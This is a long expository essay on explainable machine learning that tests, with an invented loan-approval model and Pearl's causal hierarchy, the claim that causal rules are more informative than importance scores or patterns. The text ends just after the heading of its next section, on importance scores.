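# Causal Rules as Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions

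## Predictions, explanations and causes: the ideas needed

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for the outputs of machine learning systems. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems, many of which are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. The reasons can take several forms. An importance score is a number for how much one input contributed to a prediction. A pattern is a small combination of input values that tends to occur together with a prediction. A causal rule is an if-then statement whose conditions bring about the stated output when someone intervenes to make them true. Fauvel, Masson and Fromont (2020), in *A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods*, rank causal rules as the most informative of the three. This ranking is plausible because people who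 ask "why?" usually want a cause. Testing it requires care about what predictions, explanations and causes are.

Explanations can still be necessary when a model is highly accurate. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, collects cases of models that did well for bad reasons. A classifier meant to distinguish wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background, and a whale detector relied on artefacts in the audio files. Measuring accuracy did not reveal these flaws because they did not lower performance on the test data.

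### A model and 1,000 loan applicants

A trained model is a function, so the same inputs always give the same output unless the model has built-in randomness. Training starts with a large family of possible functions and adjusts the numbers inside them until the outputs match a set of recorded cases as closely as possible. The result may be a short list of rules or a neural network that does millions of multiplications for each prediction. Training aims to match the data, and an input that is only correlated with the outcome can improve the match, just as a cause can.

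Take an invented bank with 1,000 loan applicants. Its model receives three yes/no inputs for each: whether the applicant has a high income, whether the applicant has low debt, and whether the applicant lives in a certain postcode. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model computes

approve = high income × low debt

so it approves exactly the applicants who have both. The postcode is among the inputs but has no place in the formula. Of the 500 applicants with the postcode, 450 have a high income; of the 500 without it, only 50 do. Low debt holds for 80% of every group.

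| Postcode | High income | Low debt | Applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 360 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 40 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 10 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 40 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 10 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 360 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 90 | refuse |

The model approves 400 people, 360 of the 500 with the postcode (72%) and 40 of the 500 without it (8%). The whole gap comes from income, and the postcode makes no difference to any decision. Someone who had only the postcodes and the decisions would suspect that the postcode mattered a great deal. A real lender's model would be larger and its formula harder to read, but this one is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation against the right answer.

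### One prediction or the whole model

Fauvel and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which concern a model's overall behaviour across the dataset, from local ones, which concern a particular prediction. For the bank, the formula is a global explanation. A local explanation gives the reason the model refused a particular applicant, and that reason varies from person to person. An applicant with a high income and heavy debt was refused because of the debt, while one with low debt and a modest income was refused because of the income. It is true of the model that income and debt both matter, but this doesn't identify which of them led to either refusal.

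Income matters a lot to the model overall, but changing it alone does not always change a prediction. An applicant with neither a high income nor low debt would still be refused if only the income entry changed.

Methods are also either global or local. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of the same book, lists permutation importance as a global method. This method shuffles one input's values among all the cases, then measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling the postcodes of the 1,000 applicants would not raise the error. Molnar's local methods include some that vary one input of a single case and record how its prediction changes.

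### Reading the model, or reading a stand-in for it

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors and is widely used in American courts. The rule that applies to a 19-year-old man explains the model's prediction for him.

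Fauvel and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation taken directly from the model is faithful by definition.

When a model is too complicated to read, or its owner keeps it secret, people often use a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. They run the original model on a chosen set of inputs, record its outputs, fit the simpler model to those outputs, and read that model instead. A local surrogate, such as the one that the widely used method LIME builds, does this only for inputs near the case in question. Some methods that treat the model as a sealed box don't need a surrogate. For example, changing an applicant's income entry from yes to no and running the model again shows directly whether that change affects the model's output.

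Rudin argues that a surrogate cannot be perfectly faithful to the original model, because a simple model that matched the original everywhere could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin notes that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Since both inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a reader would conclude that the model used race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they fitted a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, to COMPAS scores and read the result as an account of COMPAS.

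Suppose someone in the loan example wants a very simple surrogate and compares two candidates. "Approve if high income" agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. "Approve if postcode and low debt" agrees on 920. It errs on the 40 people who have the postcode and low debt but not high income, and on the 40 without the postcode whom the model approves. Choosing by agreement alone therefore selects the candidate that includes an input the model never uses. A surrogate that could include the right pair of inputs would find the true formula here and agree with the model on all 1,000 applicants. But this model was simple enough to read in the first place, which again supports Rudin's point.

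The score also depends on where one measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data and built local surrogates around 50 points where the network was close to undecided. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over each whole neighbourhood. Close to the point each surrogate was meant to explain, the difference was about twice as large, at 0.1094. Only 4.3% of the sampled inputs fell that close, so the neighbourhood average mostly reflected agreement farther away.

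Another of Burger's experiments used census records and explained predictions for 250 people. Shuffling the numerical or categorical columns of the sampled records changed the top-ranked input in 16% to 20% of cases, and even drawing a fresh sample from the same pool changed it in 8%. The surrogates' agreement with the model hardly changed. Two surrogates can therefore match a model's predictions about equally well but produce different explanations for the same prediction, so a high agreement score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

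### Causal models, interventions, counterfactuals and confounders

The mistake about the postcode is a mistake about causes, and there is a standard mathematical language for those. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from outside factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely one, for a gas grill:

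- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and "gas connected", "igniter" and "meat on" are 1 or 0. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and meat cooked to level 3, well done. Each equation has a direction. The flame produces the cooking, not the other way around, although ordinary algebra would let us compute either from the other.

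Outside factors can also represent whatever the modeller leaves out. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a causal model for the inputs of a loan-risk network. In this model, high income normally leads to high expenses, but an outside factor can make expenses low instead, because some high earners are thrifty.

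An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, making the flame low regardless of the knob and igniter. In the model, this intervention, written do(flame = 1), replaces the flame's equation with flame = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only from causes to effects. By contrast, *seeing* a low flame on a normally working grill suggests that somebody turned the knob to low. A randomised drug trial also intervenes, by using a coin flip to determine who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence this.

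The loan example puts numbers on the difference. Among applicants seen to have the postcode, the approval rate is 72%:

P(approve | postcode = yes) = 0.72

Now overwrite the postcode entry with "yes" on all 1,000 forms and run the model again. It approves the same 400 people as before:

P(approve | do(postcode = yes)) = 0.40

Overwriting every entry with "no" also gives 0.40.

A counterfactual describes what the outcome would have been in this same case had something been different. For example, the meat came out well done, but if the flame had been low, it would have been rare. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sets out the usual three-step calculation. First, we work out the outside factors from what actually happened. Here, the well-done meat is enough to show that the gas was connected, the knob was on high, the igniter was pressed and the meat was on.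 Second, we make the change, flame = 1. Third, we solve the equations again with the outside factors held fixed, so that the answer is about this particular dinner.

"Counterfactual" has a narrower use in explainable AI, where a "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's prediction. Finding one requires no causal model of anything beyond the predictor. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn against confusing this use with the broader one.

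A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give an example: students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude shortens the work and raises the grades, so it would be bad advice to tell struggling students to work less. They stress that more of the same data cannot expose a confounder. Doing so requires background knowledge about which causal models are plausible, or another kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

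Income may be a confounder in the loan example. If only high earners can afford to live in the postcode, then income is a common cause of living there and of approval. But the table would look the same if moving there raised people's incomes because local employers paid well.

### The model and the world

The two stories about the postcode differ about people's lives but agree about the bank's model. A causal rule can be about either. A model-level rule describes what the trained model outputs when its inputs change, for instance that entering "yes" for both income and debt makes it approve. A world-level rule describes what happens to people or things outside the model, for instance that a better-paid job makes a borrower more likely to repay. Karimi uses separate symbols for the predictive model and the causal model of the world. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should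 describe the model or the world.

Faithfulness measures only how closely an explanation matches the model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. In several cases, surrogates that closely imitated the network predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Causal links among the inputs also affect which causes are found for a prediction. Strobel and colleagues studied a network for the US food-assistance programme SNAP and searched for the causes of its predictions, once with these links and once without. Leaving the links out more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9% of the causes reported without them were spurious according to the causal model the researchers had assumed.

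### One approval, three explanations

The scores below are Shapley values for one of the 360 approved applicants who have a high income, low debt and the postcode. Shapley values divide the difference between this applicant's output, 1, and the average output, 0.4, among the inputs.

- Importance scores: high income contributed 0.45 to the approval, low debt 0.15 and the postcode 0.
- Pattern: the applicant has the postcode and low debt, and the model approves 90% of the applicants with that combination.
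- Causal rule: if someone sets the income entry to "high" and the debt entry to "low", the model approves the application, whatever the postcode.

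## The ranking that puts causal rules above scores and patterns

Fauvel and colleagues would rank these three explanations of the loan approval in the order shown, with the importance scores lowest and the causal rule highest. The ranking is part of a larger framework for comparing machine learning methods, which has six components:

- Performance: how accurate the method is next to its competitors (best, similar or below).
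- Comprehensibility: whether a person can follow the model itself (white box or black box).
- Granularity: local, global or both.
- Information type: what kind of information the explanation gives the user.
- Faithfulness: perfect or imperfect.
- User category: who can make use of the explanation, from machine learning experts to a broad audience.

Fauvel and colleagues plot each method's grades as a line across six parallel axes and do not combine them into a total score. "Causal" is the top grade on the information axis only, so a method with that grade could still predict badly.

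### Why causal rules come top

The information axis has three main grades, which in rising order are importance, patterns and causal. Fauvel and colleagues' reason for this order is that the most valuable information is close to human reasoning. They take this from *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, who hold that people think in terms of causes and counterfactuals. (Pearl's division of questions into three levels gives a more formal argument for the same order.)

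However, closeness to human reasoning depends on the audience, so it does not by itself show that an explanation's content is the "most informative." An explanation can be easy to reason with and still contain very little information. The framework does not measure how much information each grade holds, and Fauvel and colleagues did not test whether users learn more from the higher grades.

They also warn that machine learning methods usually find statistical associations, which do not reveal the causal relationships among the recorded variables or any unobserved confounders. By their account, then, ordinary machine learning does not supply the kind of explanation they rank highest.

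### Eight levels and one heart trace

Fauvel and colleagues applied the framework to classifiers of multivariate time series, which are recordings of several quantities over the same period. They split the three grades into eight levels and illustrated each level with the same five-second heart recording, which has two channels sampled 128 times a second. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the classifier has to predict whether the episode will continue, end after a minute or end immediately. The correct answer is that it will continue.

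The table gives the gist of each level in plain words.

| Grade | Level | Explanation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Features | Channel 2 mattered more than channel 1 |
| Importance | Features + Time | The same, plus which moments mattered most |
| Importance | Features + Time + Values | The same, plus the fact that channel 2 was high at those moments |
| Patterns | Uni Itemsets | Channel 1 had a very high value and a low value, at unspecified times |
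| Patterns | Multi Itemsets | Channel 1 had a very high value and channel 2 a high one, at unspecified times |
| Patterns | Uni Sequences | Channel 1 had a very high value and later a low one |
| Patterns | Multi Sequences | Channel 1 had a very high value, and then channel 2 was high and rose for a second |
| Causal | Causal | If channel 1 has a very high value, and channel 2 is then high and rises for a second, the recording belongs to this class |

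The authors call these explanations "assumptive rather than validated". They invented them to show what each level looks like and did not extract them from a trained model.

Each of the three importance levels repeats the one before and adds something, so their order is clear. The order of the later levels is more debatable. A pattern leaves out how much each channel mattered, so moving from Features + Time + Values to Uni Itemsets loses some information as well as gaining some. Multi Itemsets link the two channels but ignore the order of events, while Uni Sequences keep the order but treat each channel separately. Neither contains the other, so ranking sequences higher is a judgement that order in time is worth more than a link between channels.

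The last step in the ranking is odd because the causal rule has exactly the same conditions as the Multi Sequences pattern and differs only in grammar. A rule is causal if the output follows when someone imposes the conditions. If-then wording doesn't guarantee this, since anyone can rewrite a misleading pattern as an if-then sentence. In the loan example, "if the applicant has the postcode and low debt, the model approves" is true of 90% of the applicants who meet the conditions. But if someone enters those two values on all 1,000 forms, the model approves only the 500 people with a high income, or 50%. Entering high income and low debt on every form gets all 1,000 approved.

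To earn the top grade, the heart-trace rule would have to pass a similar test. Someone would take recordings that the classifier puts in other classes, edit them to include the very high value and the one-second rise, and check whether the classifier now predicts that the episode will continue. This requires running the classifier on altered recordings, whereas existing ones are enough to check the pattern. The heart-trace example is invented, so there is no model to run. Even a successful test would establish only a model-level rule, because editing a recording does not change the patient's heart.

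### Where the classifiers landed

Fauvel and colleagues graded three established classifiers in the framework paper, and two of their own, XEM and XCM, when they introduced them. Dynamic time warping (DTW) gives a new recording the label of the nearest labelled one, allowing for stretches in time. MLSTM-FCN is a neural network, and WEASEL+MUSE turns recordings into counts of discrete "words". Neither MLSTM-FCN nor WEASEL+MUSE produces explanations, so the researchers paired both with SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values.

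| Classifier | Source of the explanation | Information | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | Distances to the nearest labelled recording | Features + Time | Perfect |
| MLSTM-FCN | SHAP | Features + Time | Imperfect |
| WEASEL+MUSE | SHAP | Features + Time | Imperfect |
| XCM | Grad-CAM | Features + Time + Values | Perfect |
| XEM | The stretch of recording it used | Uni Sequences | Perfect |

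None of the five reached the causal level, and XEM was the only one to get past importance.

*XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses Grad-CAM to explain the predictions of a neural network, also called XCM. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network to produce a heatmap of the important parts of the input. Fauvel and colleagues tested XCM on detecting estrus in dairy cows, the short period in which a cow can become pregnant, which farmers need to identify. Each case covered four days of body temperature and six kinds of activity. XCM scored 69.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 63.1% for MLSTM-FCN. For one correct prediction, the heatmap was strongest for "over activity" on the last day, when that variable was high.

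The researchers concluded from this that XCM made the prediction mainly because of high overactivity, or low rest, on the day of estrus. This is already close to causal language, and they arrived at it by reading the heatmap alongside the values. They supported it by noting that most cows in estrus behave this way, which makes it plausible as a claim about cows. They could have checked the model directly by lowering the overactivity value and running XCM again, but they report no such check.

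*XEM* (Fauvel, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) cuts each recording into overlapping windows of a fixed length and uses a classifier to estimate the class probabilities for every window. The window with the highest probability for any class determines the label for the whole recording. The user sees that same window as the explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

They also ran XEM on the heart trace from the framework's illustration, so this recording has a real explanation as well as the invented ones. XEM supplied a one-second window, to which it gave a probability of 94.6%, and the researchers described the shape they saw there as an abnormal, constant rise on channel 2. It is hard to know how much weight the shape deserves, because XEM labelled only 7 of the 15 test recordings correctly (46.7%), when guessing among three classes would get about 5. That was still the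 best result of the 11 methods compared. With accuracy this low, even a perfectly accurate rule for how XEM labels this trace would tell a cardiologist rather little.

Another of their experiments comes much nearer to a causal rule. They built 20 artificial recordings, half of them plain sine waves and half the same waves with a square signal inserted into one dimension. XEM classified all ten test cases correctly and picked out windows containing part of the square signal. Because the two classes differ only in that signal, comparing them is as good as an intervention, and it shows that inserting the signal changes the label. XEM's grade is still Uni Sequences. The information axis does not distinguish this window, whose content demonstrably changes the output, from the heart-trace window, whose effect on the output nobody has tested.

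### Did later work reach the top level?

The authors' planned improvements to their own classifiers would not produce causal rules. For XEM, they proposed finding sequences common to the windows of each class, which would raise it to Multi Sequences. For XCM, they wanted to condense the heatmaps into similar patterns. They also intended to refine the information component.

LEXNet, a later classifier, identifies which application a stream of internet traffic belongs to. Fauvel, Chen and Rossi (2022) present it in *A Lightweight, Efficient and Explainable-by-Design Convolutional Neural Network for Internet Traffic Classification*, which cites the framework only for its definition of faithfulness. They asked the users, who were network experts, what form of explanation would be useful in their work, and on that advice chose prototypes, which are small pieces of traffic typical of one application.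 For example, a packet of size 44 in second position and a descending packet in eighth position together identify one application. Prototypes are not among the framework's eight levels, and the researchers do not present them as causal rules.

The same study casts some doubt on XCM's earlier grade of "perfect" for faithfulness, which was based on Grad-CAM. Since LEXNet's prototypes are known, the researchers could check whether other methods find them. Given as many guesses as there were prototypes, Grad-CAM located 8.2% of them and SHAP 5.9%. LEXNet is a different network from XCM, so the result does not overturn the grade, but it suggests that faithfulness needs to be checked for each model.

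One successor to XCM, *TSEM*, does claim causality. Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger (2022) replaced part of XCM's design with a component that follows long stretches of time better, and tested the resulting explanations for causality, among other properties. They replaced the input channels with random numbers one after another, produced a new heatmap each time, and measured its correlation with the original. If the heatmap hardly changed, they counted the explanation as non-causal. A heatmap method passed if its explanations were non-causal for fewer than 10% of the 320 test recordings. Three of the ten methods passed when applied to TSEM.

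Checking that the heatmap changes when the recording does is a sensible way to catch heatmaps that ignore the input. It is a weak test of causality because it measures the effect on the heatmap, not on the prediction. A copy of the recording would pass, since it changes whenever the recording does, but it would reveal nothing about the model. TSEM still gives the user an importance map, which doesn't state the conditions that bring about a class.

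Vareille, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods of Multivariate Time Series Classification through Causal Lenses*, judged existing explanation methods against causal models of the time series, in which the right explanation consists of the direct causes of the target variable. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this. So for at least three years after Fauvel and colleagues defined the causal level, none of the classifiers they and their successors built seems to have reached it.

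### Other ways to sort explanations

Two years before the framework, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) had made a different distinction. It lists several kinds of rule, including plain associations between categories and decision rules such as "if the checking balance is below 0 and the savings balance is below 100, then no credit". Decision rules already have the if-then form, but the paper treats causal explanations, which identify the conditions that "actually determine" the decision, as something further and a "novel avenue of research". To find them, it proposes replacing measures based on correlation with causal ones, for example by reweighting cases to allow for other differences between those that meet a condition and those that do not. This distinction avoids the trouble with the heart trace, because rewording a decision rule cannot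 make it a causal explanation.

Reviews of the field often sort explanations by format instead. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 350 articles and divided explanations into numbers, rules, text, images and mixtures of these. If they favor any format, it is the mixture, which they call the "most powerful". They treat causality separately, as an attribute that explanations in general should have.

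On this view, a causal claim can be a number rather than a rule. For a loan applicant with low debt and a modest income, changing the income entry to "high" moves the output from 0 to 1, and that difference of 1 has a causal meaning. Like Fauvel and colleagues, Vilone and Longo caution that models built from data exploit associations and cannot guarantee that any of them is causal. Scientists may treat an unexpected association as a hypothesis and test it by experiment, but Vilone and Longo consider that work outside the scope of explanation methods.

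## The case that causal knowledge contains the most information

Fauvel and colleagues rank causal rules highest because people think in terms of causes. A stronger argument for the ranking is that causal knowledge contains more information than statistical knowledge. One body of knowledge is more informative than another if it lets us answer all the same questions and some further ones. Causal knowledge lets us answer every statistical question and also questions about what would happen if things were different.

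### Three levels of question

The argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | Typical question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell us about Y? | How often does the model approve applicants who have the postcode? (72%) |
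| Intervention | What happens to Y if someone sets X? | How often would it approve if a clerk entered the postcode on all 1,000 forms? (40%) |
| Counterfactual | What would Y have been in this case if X had been different? | The model refused an applicant with low debt and a modest income. Would it have approved the same form with a high income? (Yes) |

A shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. As Pearl points out, the shop can't use the same records to predict what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers will react to the new price. The shop could find out with an experiment. But even an experiment does not show how patients who took a drug would have fared without it, since nobody can rerun the trial on the same patients.

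*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a drug makes a different impression at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure.

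- Association: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not.
- Intervention: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: among the patients who went without the drug and died, only 2% would have survived with it. Among those who went without it and survived, 89% would have died with it.

The drug looks excellent in the survival records but would look harmful in an experiment. The counterfactuals show that the doctors were choosing their patients well. Under their practice, 44% of all patients survive, which is more than would survive if everyone or no one received the drug.

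Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a starker case, an imaginary clinic where nobody who receives one of two treatments recovers, because doctors reserve it for the oldest patients. Yet giving that treatment to everyone would cure 40%, more than the other treatment would.

### Why the levels do not reduce to one another

Knowledge at a higher level always determines what is true at the levels below. Someone who knows what would happen to each patient under every possible intervention can predict the result of one experiment by ignoring the other interventions. They can also predict the ordinary records by considering the intervention that changes nothing, which is how *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines observation.

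The reverse fails, and two pairs of very small models are enough to prove it. The first pair separates data from experiments. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, and consider two possibilities:

- Y is a fair coin, and X copies Y.
- X is a fair coin, and Y copies X.

Either way, X and Y are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The two models produce identical data, so collecting more of it cannot distinguish them. Now someone sets X to 1. If X normally copies Y, the intervention overrides the copying and leaves Y's coin alone:

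P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2

If Y copies X, then Y becomes 1 as well:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers n variables that always agree. One is a fair coin, and each of the rest copies another variable. There are n^(n−1) such models (2 for two variables, 9 for three and a billion for ten), and they all produce the same data. Identifying the right one among a billion takes about 30 bits of information (the answers to 30 well-chosen yes/no questions), and the data contain none of it.

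The second pair shows that experimental results don't determine counterfactuals. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, decided by a fair coin, and let Y be whether the patient recovers. A second fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient. One drug has no effect, so Y = U. The other helps some patients and harms others, so Y equals X when U is 0 and the opposite of X when U is 1.

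| U | Useless drug | Mixed drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never recovers | Recovers only with the drug |
| 1 | Always recovers | Recovers only without the drug |

The useless drug helps nobody, while the mixed drug helps half the patients and harms the other half. Yet in a trial of either drug, half the patients who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. Any other experiment on X and Y also gives the same results for both drugs. The drugs differ in what would have happened without treatment to a patient who took the drug and recovered. If the drug is useless, U must be 1, and the patient would have recovered anyway. If the drug is mixed, U must be 0, and the patient would not have recovered without it.

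Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain why a trial cannot tell these drugs apart. A trial measures the distribution of outcomes with the treatment and, separately, without it. It never shows both outcomes for the same patient, so it cannot determine how often the same patient would recover both with and without the treatment. Ibeling and Icard construct cases between these two drugs, where a small share of patients recover only with the treatment and an equal share only without it. The experimental results are the same whatever that share is.

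Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. They say that a higher level "collapses" to a lower one, for a given causal model, if every model that gives the same answers as that model at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that it has a collapse is zero.

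For data and experiments, they prove the stronger result that collapse never happens. Whatever the true model, some other model fits the same data but predicts different experimental results. For instance, if the variables are correlated, a model in which a single hidden factor produces all of them and none affects any other can always fit the data.

The theorem guarantees that some higher-level question stays open, but information from lower levels can still narrow the range of possible answers. In Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, 25% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it. These rates imply that between 15% and 40% of all patients would die with the drug but live without it. The true share, calculated from the model's equations, is 22.5%. Researchers can also add assumptions, such as a known causal graph, which sometimes settle a question. But Ibeling and Icard prove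 that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference from experimental results.

Ibeling and Icard note an exception that matters for machine learning: in a fully deterministic model, experiments determine all the counterfactuals. The two drugs were indistinguishable only because each patient had a hidden coin that nobody could hold fixed while changing the treatment. A trained model without built-in randomness has no such coin, so the bank can rerun a loan application with one entry changed and everything else the same, and the result is the counterfactual. For model-level rules, then, the important gap is between observing the model's outputs and changing its inputs.

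Philosophers have defended similar views of explanation. David Lewis argued in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This favours causal content but not rules in particular, since a number can also carry information about causes. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is closer to the argument from levels. For Woodward, an explanation has to show how the outcome would change under interventions, so that people can use it to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. A natural way to judge explanations, then, is by how many of these questions they answer.

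### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi applies the three levels to explainable AI in the position paper that also supplied the three-step calculation of counterfactuals. The paper divides requests for explanation into six kinds:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
- How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
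- Why did the model make this particular decision?
- Why would the decision have differed if the input had been different?

Karimi assigns the questions about data to association, those about the model's workings to intervention, and those about particular decisions to counterfactuals. According to Karimi's sufficiency theorem, anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. According to the necessity theorem, a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the distribution of its outside factors, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

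These results are less strong than they sound because they follow mostly from a definition. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts, so it is unsurprising that having the true model is sufficient. The substantive claim is that a structural causal model yields an answer at each of the three levels, which was already part of Pearl's theory.

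The necessity theorem relies on the assumption that, for any two different models under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The theorem is just this assumption applied to the case where one of the two models is true, so a wrong model must differ from the true one on at least one question.

The assumption is plausible for many models. Setting X to 1 distinguishes "X copies Y" from "Y copies X", for example, and Karimi makes the same point about causal graphs that fit the same data but have an arrow reversed. But it isn't true of all models if the questions are only about what is observed, what interventions would do and what would have happened otherwise. In the useless drug example, replacing Y = U with Y = 1 − U doesn't change the data, experimental results or counterfactuals about X and Y, because U is a fair coin. Ibeling and Icard regard such differences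 as irrelevant details.

Karimi's question about underlying factors could still separate the two versions if a complete answer had to include the equation itself. In that case, the theorem means that nobody can state the right equations without having them. It would be better, and would lose little of value, to weaken the theorem so that it requires the true model only up to differences that no what-if question can detect.

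Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautological and replies that they define an ideal, as the Bayes optimal classifier does. That classifier is the most accurate one possible for a given prediction problem. Researchers rarely have access to it, but it defines what they are trying to approximate. The true causal model would likewise define what explanation methods are trying to approximate, even though researchers usually can't find it.

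This is a reasonable defence of having a target, but Karimi's theorems have no equivalent of a classifier's error rate, which measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. They separate exactly right answers from all others without measuring how close a wrong answer comes, so they give no way to compare an accurate importance score with a rough causal rule, or one incomplete rule with another. Karimi lists approximate causal models among the topics for further research, and accepts that scores and heatmaps may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

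The paper also describes an opposing view, that structural causal models may be the wrong tool for representing human explanations. People reason about physical events in terms of objects, forces, mass and friction. They ask what would have happened if a certain object had been absent, or if a sensible person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express as equations over a fixed list of variables. Karimi suggests adding more abstract layers to the models but concedes that this work is unfinished and that critics think a different framework may be necessary.

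If the critics are right, one of the two reasons for putting causal rules first can hold without the other. A complete causal model would still answer the most questions, but it might not resemble the way people think. For example, Karimi says that even a perfect causal model of the pixels in an image would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use.

### A rule is only a fragment of a causal model

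The argument from levels applies to complete bodies of knowledge: all the data, all the experimental results and all the counterfactuals. A single causal rule contains only a small part of the information at its level, so the ranking does not necessarily apply to it.

The loan example has three yes/no inputs, so there are eight possible forms. Since the model has no randomness, the answer to any what-if question about it is its output for one of those forms. The rule "if high income and low debt, then approve" fixes the output for two of them, the form with the postcode and the form without it. The model could approve or reject each of the other six, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible models. Adding "and only then" to the rule fixes all eight outputs and leaves one model.

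| What someone knows | Outputs fixed | Models still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 8 | 256 |
| If high income and low debt, then approve | 2 of 8 | 64 |
| If high income and low debt, and only then, approve | 8 of 8 | 1 |

For an approved applicant with a high income, low debt and the postcode, the form could have been filled in seven other ways. The rule without "only then" covers just one of them, since it implies that the model would still have approved the applicant without the postcode. It leaves open what would have happened with heavy debt or a modest income, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. The rule would be equally true of a model that approved everyone. By Woodward's standard it would not yet explain the approval, because it identifies no change that would have led to a refusal.

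Rules with more conditions cover even fewer inputs. With yes/no inputs, a rule with k conditions fixes the output for one in 2^k possible inputs. A rule with two conditions, like this one, covers a quarter of them, and a rule with five covers about 3%. The invented heart-trace rule has conditions on a recording made up of 1,280 numbers, and it does not determine the classifier's output for recordings that fail to meet them.

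A pattern can sometimes fix as many outputs as a rule. The model approves 90% of the 400 applicants with the postcode and low debt. Of these applicants, 360 have a high income and 40 do not. Suppose someone knows these numbers, and also knows that the model has no randomness and uses only the three entries. All 360 must then get the same decision, and so must all 40. The only way to reach 90% is to approve the 360 and refuse the 40. The pattern therefore fixes two of the eight outputs, as many as the rule without "only then". Unlike that rule, it also shows that lowering the income entry turns an approval into a refusal for someone with the postcode and low debt.

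This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because turning the frequency into a what-if answer required causal knowledge, namely that the decision depends on those three entries and nothing else. Without that knowledge, the same 90% could have come from a model that approved nine in ten of these applicants at random, whatever their income.

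## The case for importance scores, and what a score leaves out

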